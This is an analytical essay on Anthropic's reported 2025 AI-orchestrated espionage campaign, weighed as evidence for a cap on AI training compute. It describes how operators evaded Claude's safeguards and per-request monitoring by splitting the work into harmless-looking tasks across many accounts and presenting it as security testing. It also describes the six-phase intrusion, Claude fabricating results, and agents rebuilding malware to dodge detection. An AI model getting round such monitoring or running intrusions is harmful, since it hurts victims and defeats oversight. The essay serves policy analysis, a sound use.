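# The AI-run cyber espionage campaigns reported in 2025 as evidence for a cap on AI training

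## Why would a hacking campaign bear on a cap on AI training?

A cap on AI training is an internationally agreed limit on how much computation may go into any new AI model. Several research groups have drafted agreements that contain such a limit, but no states have signed one. The drafts rest mostly on forecasts about models that nobody has built yet. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's coding agent to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. If this account is right, a model already on the market could do much of a skilled intruder's job, and supporters and opponents of a cap can argue from an actual case as well as from forecasts.

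### Training compute, agents and intrusions

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are arithmetic operations on numbers that can have a fractional part. People write these large totals as powers of ten. A total of 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, 10^25 is ten times that, and 10^27 is a thousand times 10^24.

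*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example of the scale. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 5,300 chips a week, or one chip about a century, and longer in practice because chips rarely work at full speed. Actual models have used more than 10^24 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, a figure from its developer, and outside estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models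 at a given date, so GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is.

A model by itself takes in text and puts out text. A coding agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line and a web browser, so that it can write code, run it, read the result and continue without a person typing each step. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that splits up the work, keeps records and connects the model to the tools. Writing a scaffold involves no training of the model, but it can change what the model achieves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions models that reportedly showed more hacking ability when outsiders used scaffolds than pre-release tests had measured. A limit on training compute does not cover ability added in this way.

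Break-ins to computer networks tend to follow the same course. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out which machines and programs the target exposes to the internet and where they look weak. The attacker then gets in by exploiting a flaw in one of those programs or logging in with a stolen password, and uses that foothold to collect more passwords and reach machines that are inaccessible from outside. In an espionage operation, the goal is to find valuable files and copy them out. Software has long helped with each of these stages, but a person has had to link them, and skilled people are scarce. Security researchers therefore worry more about automation of the whole sequence than about a clever tool for any one stage, because an attacker could hit far more targets with the same staff.

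### Why the limit counts operations when the worry is capability

The worry behind a cap on AI training is what a model can do, so the obvious rule would forbid models with certain capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls limits on capability the ideal, but proposes limiting compute, the amount of calculation used in training, instead. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it once it exists, and MIRI argues that by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. They can estimate compute before training starts, from the model's planned design and the amount of data, and large developers already do so because the runs cost millions of dollars.

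A treaty that limited AI capability directly would depend on a measurement that nobody yet makes well. Researchers can forecast capability only roughly. They have found regularities, called scaling laws, that link training compute to a model's loss, a score for how badly the model predicts data. But no formula predicts from that score whether a model can break into a bank's systems. Particular skills can also arrive abruptly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. Even tests on a finished model are unreliable, because they can overstate what it will do in the field and miss abilities that the testers failed to draw out.

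A cap on AI training also has a diplomatic advantage, because rival states will want to check on each other and can do so by checking chips. The draft treaty from MIRI's staff, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies on chips for verification. Advanced AI training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors can locate them, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. Heim and Koessler point out that a company that rents out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. Small clusters are harder to find, but they are slow. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so someone might notice the training before it finished.

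Training compute is convenient to regulate, but it is only loosely connected to the danger the rule is meant to address. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, describe a chain of imperfect correlations from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets defend themselves. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter. The European Union's AI Act more or less works that way. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute has to notify the European Commission, test the model and deal with the risks it finds.

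A cap is much harsher, because it forbids the model outright. Heim and Koessler also hold that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, so their paper gives little support to a low cap. The case for a low cap needs MIRI's additional claim that testing after training comes too late. It also requires accepting some guesswork, because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a dangerous model, and MIRI says its own figure would be a gamble. Because of this uncertainty, MIRI sets its proposed limit well below the present frontier.

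Critics think training compute is too poor a proxy for risk to justify any fixed limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Her objection has become stronger since 2024, because a growing share of progress has come from outside the initial large training run. Some of it comes from post-training, the further training of a model after that run, for example to make it better at using tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the initial run can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would, although further training typically adds only around 1 per cent to the total compute counted.

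A model can also make up for less training by using more computation at the time of use, either working through long intermediate steps or trying many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that works like this. The paper presents this hundredfold reduction as a possibility rather than a measured rate. There is little doubt, though, that computation at the time of use can replace some training, and this matters for hacking in particular because a coding agent may run for hours on a single target. None of the existing legal thresholds that the paper reviews places any duty on computation at the time of use.

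People debating a cap on training compute cannot calculate a model's hacking ability from its FLOP, so they have to look at what models of roughly known size have done, including in real intrusions. If a model trained with compute C carries out a dangerous task, then the training compute needed for that task is at most C, given the methods of the time and the scaffold around the model. Scaling laws don't provide even this upper bound. The true requirement could be far lower, and one incident cannot show how much lower.

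### Four premises

To get from Anthropic's report to a statement about a cap, one has to accept four things:

1. The campaign happened as Anthropic described it.
2. The AI did most of the work.
3. What the AI did was dangerous.
4. The model lies within what a given cap permits.

**Thus:** dangerous cyber capability already exists in a model that the cap would permit.

The first premise depends on ordinary evidence, and it is important because the company that published the account also sells the model. The second matters because, if experienced hackers did the thinking and used Claude only to type faster, the campaign is mainly evidence about those hackers rather than about AI.

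Premise 3 looks innocent and is probably the hardest to settle. An AI can do nearly all the work in an attack and add very little danger, if the same people could have managed it with existing software and a few more colleagues. What counts is uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with the model than without it. The word "dangerous" also has to match the purpose of the cap. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, and MIRI regards even today's frontier models as not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense". On that standard a spying operation against 30 targets, however automated, does not show that the limit sits in the wrong place. Somebody who wants a cap in order to keep hacking tools away from criminals would read the same event quite differently. (The two aims do overlap: Scher and colleagues list wide-scale cyberattacks among the risks that a halt would reduce.)

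Premise 4 can't be true or false until someone specifies the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares draft agreements with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so one agreement may forbid a model that another allows. The word "permits" is also ambiguous. A cap can permit a model because it falls under the limit or because it predates the agreement. MIRI's draft, for example, lets people keep using existing models, including those above its limit.

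An argument can be doubtful even when each of its premises is fairly likely. As an illustration, if a reader gives each of the first three premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is about 51 per cent, and none of the three is about a cap yet.

If all four premises hold, one person might conclude that the cap is too high, because a dangerous model fits under it, and should be lowered. Another might conclude that the cap comes too late, because restricting future training doesn't remove an ability that already exists, and that governments would do better to work on defences and on controlling access to the models. They disagree about questions the premises don't settle, such as whether anyone can still withdraw the ability from circulation and how much more dangerous the next generation of models would be. A government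 could also accept both conclusions, giving up on containing the present models but still setting a lower limit for new ones. Anthropic instead argued that the abilities the attackers used also make Claude crucial for defence, and that this justifies continuing development under better safeguards.

Rejecting only premise 4 reverses what the evidence supports. If the model is above the cap and has no exemption, the campaign is an example of what the cap is meant to prevent, and the cap's supporters can cite it in favour of the limit as drafted.

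Rejecting any of the other premises means the campaign no longer supports either side's conclusion. If the campaign did not happen as described, there may be no event of the kind the argument needs. If people did most of the hacking, or if the AI's share added no real danger, then the model has not shown the ability that one side wants to forbid and the other thinks has already spread. Laboratory tests or later incidents might still support either conclusion.

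The public reaction split along these lines almost immediately. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, US senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher AI regulation, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In December 2025 two more senators, Hassan and Ernst, wrote to the US National Cyber Director about an "emerging national security threat". They attributed the facts to Anthropic and asked for coordination across the government, but not for a limit on training. If LeCun's criticism holds, the campaign can't be used as evidence for stricter rules or for the view that a cap comes too late.

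## What did Anthropic report about the September 2025 campaign?

Anthropic has given three accounts of the campaign. On 13 November 2025 it published a 13-page report and a shorter summary page for general readers. On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to ask the company to testify, and on 17 December Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, appeared before two of the committee's subcommittees. His testimony, printed in the committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), fills in several points missing from the November report. The three accounts agree on the outline, but some differences in wording change what Anthropic is claiming.

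### Detection and response

In mid-September 2025 one of Anthropic's automated monitoring systems flagged suspicious use of Claude, and staff immediately began to investigate. Graham testified that the detection came within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. The attacks therefore began around the start of September at the earliest, unless Anthropic could not confirm some earlier activity. Over the next ten days staff determined the operation's extent and banned accounts as they found them, so some accounts may have stayed in use for more than three weeks after the first attack.

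At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection took two weeks. Graham answered that the group hid the origin of its traffic behind a private network and split the attack into parts that looked harmless on their own. He added in his written statement that the group spread these parts over many accounts, which ran separate copies of the model against different targets. A monitor that judges requests one at a time can miss an attack like this, because only the combination looks like a break-in.

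The roughly 30 targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic does not name them or say how many were in each sector. Most of the attempts failed. The investigators confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and Anthropic says the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. The company can see only what people do with Claude, so any intrusion the group completed by other means would probably be missing from the count.

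Magaziner and Andrew Ogles, one of the two chairmen, described the campaign as an attack on the United States. Neither the November report nor Graham's written statement identifies an American victim, and the statement refers to "foreign governments and global companies". Some of the companies may have been American, but Anthropic has not said whether any were.

Anthropic told the affected organisations and the authorities what it had found. Graham testified that it also passed technical indicators to partners, including other leading AI developers with which it has agreements to share threat information. Anthropic did not publish any indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others look for the same intruder. Its November report attributes the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group but gives no evidence for the attribution.

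Anthropic says it has since improved its classifiers, the programs that sort suspicious requests from harmless ones, and has begun building systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier. Its investigators used Claude extensively to go through the data from the case.

### How the attackers put the system together

The group used Claude Code through many accounts, without breaking into Anthropic or altering the model. It ran Claude Code inside a scaffold it had written itself, which Anthropic calls a framework. The operators presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing.

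A person entered a target, and the system broke the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network, checking whether a password worked or copying data. Each job went to an instance of Claude, a running copy of the model with its own session. The system tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from different sessions. It also used one instance's findings to frame the next request. An instance could therefore do its job without information about the whole attack.

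According to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*, the most important feature of such a set-up is that the agent chooses its next step based on the last result. An ordinary script follows steps its author wrote in advance, and it can fail when a target differs from what the author expected.

For the technical work, the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools, including network scanners, password crackers, and programs for attacking databases and analysing software. Security professionals use the same tools to test their employers' defences. The instances of Claude operated them through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside software. Most of the code the group wrote itself was for these connections, and Anthropic found little sign of custom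 malware or advanced exploit development.

Anthropic concludes that attackers increasingly gain their abilities by combining widely available parts, and it expects the method to spread. A cap on training compute would apply to only one of the parts used in this campaign, the model.

Anthropic's report does not make entirely clear how Claude and the scaffold divided the planning. One passage describes Claude as the "orchestration system" that broke complex attacks into separate tasks. The next paragraph describes it as an "execution engine" inside a larger system whose orchestration logic keeps track of the attack. The two descriptions can both be true, for example if one instance of Claude did the planning while ordinary software kept the records. But the report does not show how much of the strategy came from the model, and Anthropic has not published the framework.

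### The six phases of an attack

Anthropic divides an attack into six phases, which are partly a way of organising its account. Some of the mapping it places in phase 2, for instance, took place inside a network the group had already entered, although Anthropic describes how Claude got into networks under phase 3.

In Phase 1, people chose the targets. Once an operator entered a target, the scaffold set Claude to work on several targets in parallel. Anthropic describes the AI's direct involvement at this stage as minimal.

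Claude carried out phase 2, reconnaissance, with almost no human guidance. It listed each target's internet-facing systems, examined how users logged in to them and noted possible weaknesses, keeping the information about each target separate. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the victim's internal network and picked out valuable systems such as databases. Across the other targets, it catalogued hundreds of services and connection points. Claude then reported its findings, and the operators decided what to do next.

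Claude spent phase 3 looking for flaws it could exploit, writing code to exploit them and testing whether the code worked. In an example Anthropic gives, Claude scanned a target and found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. Claude then wrote an exploit and confirmed that it worked. After a person reviewed the findings and approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in and started exploring the internal services. This took Claude one to four hours and the person two to ten minutes.

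The operator's approval in this example came fairly late. Claude had apparently already tried the exploit on the target and received a response before the operator looked at the findings, so the operator was deciding whether to go further.

In phase 4, Claude moved deeper into the network. It collected passwords and other credentials from the systems it had reached, tried them on other systems, and recorded which credentials worked on which systems and with what privileges. This gave it access to more systems, including internal databases and logging systems.

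Anthropic's descriptions of the human role in phase 4 do not quite match. In its overview, people authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through the network. In the detailed account, they reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems", which would leave Claude free to enter all the others. If the detailed account is accurate, much of the movement inside victims' networks happened without anyone approving it.

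Anthropic reports that Claude acted most autonomously in phase 5, data collection. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases, extracted data, identified proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value, which spared human analysts from reading through it all. The report's other timed example, a database theft in this phase, took two to six hours of Claude's work and five to 20 minutes of a person's. Claude logged in with stolen credentials and copied out account details, including password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack). It created a hidden account for getting back in later, downloaded the results and wrote a summary. A person then reviewed the findings and approved the final selection of data to take.

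The order of events is odd here too, because Claude downloaded the complete results to a "local system" before the operator approved anything. If that system belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim's network and the operator was only choosing what to keep. If it was inside the victim's network, the approval still controlled whether the data got out. Anthropic does not specify which it was. In either case, Claude had created the hidden account before the operator's review, and the example contains no separate approval for that step.

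Phase 6, documentation, ran alongside the others and needed no human involvement. Claude kept structured notes on the services it found, the credentials it collected, the data it took and the methods it used. With these notes, an attack could resume after an interruption without an operator reconstructing what had happened, and one operator could take over from another. Some operations continued over several days. Anthropic has evidence suggesting that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying once the first intrusion had achieved its aims. If so, banning the accounts would not by itself have removed the intruders from those networks.

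On its summary page, Anthropic estimates that each hacking campaign had "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" for people. Counting the decisions phase by phase gives a similar number. An operator chose the target, then approved the exploit, some or all of the use of stolen credentials, and the data to take.

The timed examples suggest how little human attention this might require. Together they add up to between seven and 30 minutes of a person's time per target, compared with three to ten hours of Claude's. At that rate, one operator could take 30 targets through both stages with 3.5 to 15 hours of work. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic does not say the examples were typical, most targets never reached the data theft stage, and the times may leave out some of the checking that Claude's false results required.

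### The headline figures

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently and that people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the effort. Tactical work means the individual steps of an attack, as opposed to choosing targets and giving approvals. Anthropic says it based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it does not show the calculation.

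The accounts also differ in what the figure measures. On its summary page, Anthropic gives it as 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign", without the word "tactical". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group had automated about 80 to 90 per cent of the work that previously required humans. A network scan, for instance, counts as tactical work but hardly as work that previously required a human, because free software automated such scans long ago.

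Press reports mostly followed the broader wording. Smith (2025), in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, attributed the figure to the company but applied it to all the work done in the attack. Help Net Security's headline gave only the upper end of the range. At the December hearing, Josh Brecheen, one of the subcommittee chairmen, said that complex attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction". Graham's written statement for the same hearing described an operation that still needed a human operator at several decision points.

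Anthropic also corrected its claim about the campaign's speed. Its summary page originally gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is perhaps a thousand times slower.

Even the corrected rate is too fast for someone typing each request, and Anthropic treats it as proof that the model was working autonomously rather than just answering an operator's questions. The rate does show that software was issuing the requests, but it is weaker evidence that the model was making the decisions, because an ordinary script can send requests just as quickly. Anthropic's other evidence, which is more specific to the model, is that far more data went into Claude than text came out. This is what one would expect if Claude was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person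 to read.

Graham's team made a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. That would make Claude's share ten elevenths, or about 91 per cent, close to the top of the published range. Both estimates come from the same company looking at the same activity, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

Anthropic also believes this is the first documented case of a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", and the first in which an AI agent gained access to confirmed high-value targets. It compares the campaign with an operation it identified in June 2025 and described in a report that August under the name "vibe hacking". In that operation, the attacker began with access through compromised VPNs, which staff use to reach internal systems from outside, and people stayed closely involved in directing the work. In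 the September campaign, Claude found the way in itself, and there were more targets and less frequent human involvement.

Both claims are about documented cases, so a similar earlier attack that nobody noticed or published would not contradict them. The claim about human intervention depends a good deal on the word "largely", given the approvals in the phases above. An outsider cannot check the claim about high-value targets without knowing who the victims were.

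Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The model is not named

The November report refers only to "Claude" and "Claude Code" and does not name a specific model. Claude Code can run on different Claude models, so its name does not identify which one was used. Anthropic also does not say whether all the instances in the campaign used the same model. Because many instances did separate jobs, the group could have used one model for planning and a cheaper one for routine scans.

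Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is slightly more specific. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says that attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, three lines within the Claude family. It also says that none of the misuse involved the newer Fable or Mythos models, except for one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). But the period begins after the GTG-1002 campaign ended, and a line such as Sonnet includes several models released at different times.

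The date of the campaign narrows the possible models to the Claude models that customers could use in September 2025. Comparing the campaign with a proposed cap requires estimating the training compute of each one.

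## Is there evidence beyond Anthropic's own report?

Every detail in the account above comes from Anthropic. Within three days of the November 2025 report, security researchers complained that nobody outside the company could check it.

### The missing evidence

An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn made the fullest version of the complaint in a post of 16 November, which the technology news site The Stack quoted at length. djnn thought the report "smells like bullshit". djnn argued that the main purpose of a threat intelligence report is to describe an attack in enough detail for other organisations to look for it on their own networks. Such reports normally give the attackers' internet domains and addresses, the names of their tools, and hashes, which are short codes that each identify a particular malicious file. They often also list the attackers' methods by their numbers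 in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Anthropic gave none of these. It mentioned kinds of tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, but didn't name any. djnn also wanted to know what the group had stolen, who was at risk and how a defender would recognise an AI agent on a network.

Anthropic's report did not include indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' addresses. These would have warned other organisations, and a company that found one in its logs could have come forward and confirmed part of the story. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, contrasted the report with an advisory on Chinese state espionage that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had recently issued with agencies in other countries. The advisory included detailed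 indicators, so any organisation could search its own records. Readers of Anthropic's report could not learn whether they were among the targets unless Anthropic contacted them.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, also criticised the lack of indicators, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. He separately argued that the attack did not matter much. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported his view that the actions Anthropic described were already possible with existing tools. In a post that appears in DigitPatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, he put the likely operational impact at zero, because existing detection systems would probably recognise the open-source tools the group used.

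Other critics pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest. Daniel Card, another security professional, called the affair "a marketing stunt". The Stack cited a 2024 episode in which Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that its Opus model could read source code and find the kind of complex flaws that advanced hacking groups exploit. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have made up both the flaw and the fix in Clinton's example. Clinton replied that he had been writing for a non-expert audience. The episode has no direct bearing on the 2025 campaign, but it means that a senior person at Anthropic had already published an impressive hacking result that an outsider discredited.

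Anthropic's commercial motive is a better reason to suspect that it exaggerated the case than that it invented it. The company gains if customers and governments believe Claude can do skilled security work. But it also had to admit that a hostile group ran attacks through its product for up to two weeks before anyone noticed, and that the model kept making up results. A company inventing a story to impress customers would probably have left those parts out. Overstating the AI's share of the work would be much easier, since no outsider can count the steps.

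The critics' objections also differ in whether they cast doubt on Anthropic's account. If Beaumont is right that existing tools could already do all this, Anthropic is claiming nothing very surprising, which makes its account easier to believe but less important. Murray, who works at the University of Melbourne, similarly reasoned that a coding agent could be expected to manage many of the tasks in an intrusion because they resemble ordinary programming. His one reason to be wary of the account was that the attackers seemed to have got Claude to work more reliably than it usually does. He suggested that Claude's false claims of success might explain why the group broke into only a few of its roughly 30 targets.

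Even a full set of indicators would have proved less than the critics implied. Traces on a victim's network can show that somebody broke in, from which addresses and with which tools. They rarely show whether a person or a model chose each command, because Claude used the same programs a human intruder would. That evidence is in Anthropic's records of Claude's inputs and outputs. An outside investigator would need those records to check the 80 to 90 per cent figure, and there is no sign that Anthropic has let one read them.

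### What the December hearing added

Logan Graham testified under oath on 17 December 2025. Lying to Congress is a crime, so the oath makes outright invention even less likely. But Graham works for Anthropic and was passing on the results of its own investigation, so he is not an independent witness.

His most useful addition was Anthropic's reasons for attributing the campaign to China, which the November report had left out. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic relied on three kinds of evidence: technical traces from the hidden network the group used to reach its Claude accounts, a match between the targets and organisations that the Chinese state is known to go after, and the operators' work schedule. They kept to a Chinese working day, including a lunch break, and stopped for Chinese national holidays.

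The network is probably the best of this evidence, because investigators can sometimes match such infrastructure to earlier operations. But Graham did not describe it in any detail, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison, and they cannot judge the match between targets without knowing who the targets were. The working hours suggest people with office jobs rather than hobbyists, but a careful group could fake them, and they also fit Singapore, Taiwan and the Philippines, which share Beijing's time zone.

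The holidays are hard to reconcile with a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September, because China's autumn public holidays in 2025 began on 1 October. Graham may have meant earlier activity on the same accounts or later attempts to return, but he did not explain. The attribution may still be right, but "high confidence" is Anthropic's own assessment of evidence that remains mostly private.

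The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, also asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic, an American company, if China was doing so well in AI. Graham answered, in effect, that they used Claude because it was better than Chinese models, and he used this to argue for keeping controls on chip exports.

Anthropic passed technical indicators to its partners, which weakens djnn's objection a little because the partners could compare them with their own records. But the partners do not seem to have published anything, so the public cannot tell whether they found a match.

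The committee did not press Graham on any of this. Members asked how the group had got past Anthropic's monitoring and what the government should do next, and they treated the campaign as established. When Representative Dale Strong asked what CISA and its parent department could see of such incidents, Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics. Representative Josh Brecheen asked which part of the department had worked with Anthropic, so that the committee could thank it, and Graham offered to follow up later. The hearing therefore did not establish which authorities had received the evidence or whether any of them had tested it.

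### Has anyone else confirmed the case?

No government agency, victim or other company appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign. Several official-looking documents describe it, but their information comes from Anthropic.

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) described the campaign in a letter inviting Anthropic's chief executive to testify. The letter spends two pages on the campaign and calls it consequential for homeland security, but its footnotes cite only Anthropic's report and a *Wall Street Journal* article from the same day.

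MITRE has since added the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue, supplying the list of techniques that djnn had found missing. The entry covers around 25 techniques, from scanning blocks of addresses to creating a hidden local account. MITRE gives the same single citation for each, and its descriptions follow Anthropic's account closely. The entry makes the case easier for defenders to use but adds no new observations. MITRE is slightly more cautious than Anthropic about the culprit, calling it a "likely China nexus espionage actor".

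Google might have been able to say more, but Royal Hansen, one of its vice presidents for security, did not claim at the hearing that Google had seen the same group. Sitting beside Graham, he spoke of "the attack described by Anthropic", accepted the account as a basis for discussion, and noted that the attackers had largely used commodity tools.

The silence is only weak evidence against Anthropic. Companies rarely disclose that spies have stolen their secrets, and governments may stay quiet so they can keep watching an intruder. US agencies do sometimes speak publicly about the misuse of American AI. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions a joint advisory of September 2026 in which the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation. No similar public statement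 seems to exist for GTG-1002.

Anthropic staff have added a few details. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a Linux operating system that comes with security testing tools, and that the victims included critical infrastructure in more than one country. The November report had mentioned technology companies and government agencies. Both details make the account more specific, but they are no easier for outsiders to check than the original.

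Independent evidence exists for a weaker claim, that the method can work. According to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University built a similar framework earlier in 2025 and used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. The experiment shows that a model of that period was capable of this kind of work, but not that a Chinese group used one this way in September.

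### What other reports from 2025 described

Anthropic was not alone in reporting AI misuse by hackers that year, but the models in the other reports did rather different jobs.

In its August report, Anthropic (2025) wrote that criminals were using AI throughout their operations, from profiling victims to automatically running services for customers. Its best-known case was an extortion operation that it called "vibe hacking". Anthropic has since explained that in vibe hacking, an operator gives the AI a general goal, such as using a stolen password to find valuable data, and leaves it to examine the system, write and run scripts, and repeat until it succeeds. On this description, Claude ran parts of the intrusion as well as writing code for it, although people directed the work closely.

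According to The Stack, OpenAI said in an October 2025 threat report that attackers had used its models to write basic prototypes of command-and-control software, which intruders use to send orders to infected machines. OpenAI judged the results consistent with malware of low to middling maturity. People still did the hacking, and OpenAI's assessment does not suggest that it saw a new capability.

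At the December hearing, Google's Hansen told the House Committee on Homeland Security that government-backed hackers had until recently used AI mostly for routine jobs, such as research, troubleshooting and writing text. He said that over the past year Google's analysts had found malware that uses a language model while it is running to write malicious scripts, disguise its own code or produce functions as needed. Such malware can change during an attack, which makes it harder to recognise from a fixed signature.

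Google's Hansen called this a "new operational phase" of AI abuse, though still at an early stage. He said in his spoken statement that attackers were "deploying" such malware in active operations, but in the written version he said they were "experimenting with" it. In both versions, the model supplied code to a program that someone had already planted. Hansen did not describe a model deciding how to move through a network.

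The security company Volexity reported the 2025 case that depends least on an AI developer's own account. Its 8 October report on UTA0388, a group with suspected links to China, included the indicators and methods that Anthropic left out of its own report a month later. According to The Stack, Volexity had high confidence that the group used language models to assist its operations. Volexity conceded that no single piece of evidence could prove this and relied on the overall pattern, including the pace and variety of the campaigns and some decisions that made no sense for a human attacker.

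An outside firm like Volexity can examine the attack but has to guess at the AI behind it, while a developer like Anthropic can read the requests to its model but sees much less of what happened on the victim's side. The best evidence would come from a victim or its security firm matching its own logs to the developer's records of the same intrusion. Nobody seems to have published such a match for GTG-1002 or UTA0388.

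Among these reports, only Anthropic's describe a model that carried out much of an intrusion itself. That may be because attackers preferred Claude, which Graham thought they had probably chosen for its coding and agentic abilities. It may also be because Anthropic looks harder for this kind of misuse or is more willing to describe it this way. The 2025 reports do not contain enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

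### Espionage cases from 2026

The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are the main evidence on whether the GTG-1002 campaign was a one-off. They cannot confirm Anthropic's account of that campaign, because Anthropic also observed these cases, relied on the same kind of records, and decided how much of the work to credit to Claude. If Anthropic tends to overstate Claude's share, its other reports will repeat the error.

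The newer report addresses part of djnn's complaint. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the cases and named some of the malware, so defenders can search for these intruders themselves and may eventually confirm or correct Anthropic's account.

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a Russian espionage operation. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz". Anthropic says its attribution agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. Anthropic found that the group had planned, scouted or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and they included ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks.

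The group used AI at every stage. It broke in mainly through a form of phishing that abuses the genuine sign-in process for cloud email. Claude helped build the phishing platform and carried out parts of the intrusions under the operators' direction, running commands on victims' systems, collecting passwords and moving through networks. Other agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then prepared it for use. Defenders ordinarily gain some time by publishing a signature for a piece of malware, because attackers then have to rewrite the malware. Anthropic argues that automation could remove that delay, "at least in theory".

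Some of these attacks clearly succeeded. The group took mail from at least eight organisations through its email platform. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. But many of the listed targets had no reported breach. CyberScoop nonetheless wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, where Anthropic had said "targeted".

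This case also comes closest to having outside support. The group compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to pages that offered them malware. Microsoft's threat researchers reported on the technique in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic cites Microsoft's work for the method of theft and malware delivery, but not as evidence that AI agents ran the operation. If Microsoft and Anthropic are describing the same intruders, Microsoft's report helps confirm that the attacks took place, but Anthropic is still the only source for Claude's part in them.

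GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, Hunan. Two were computing undergraduates. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says some of what the group collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not say that the state ran the operation.

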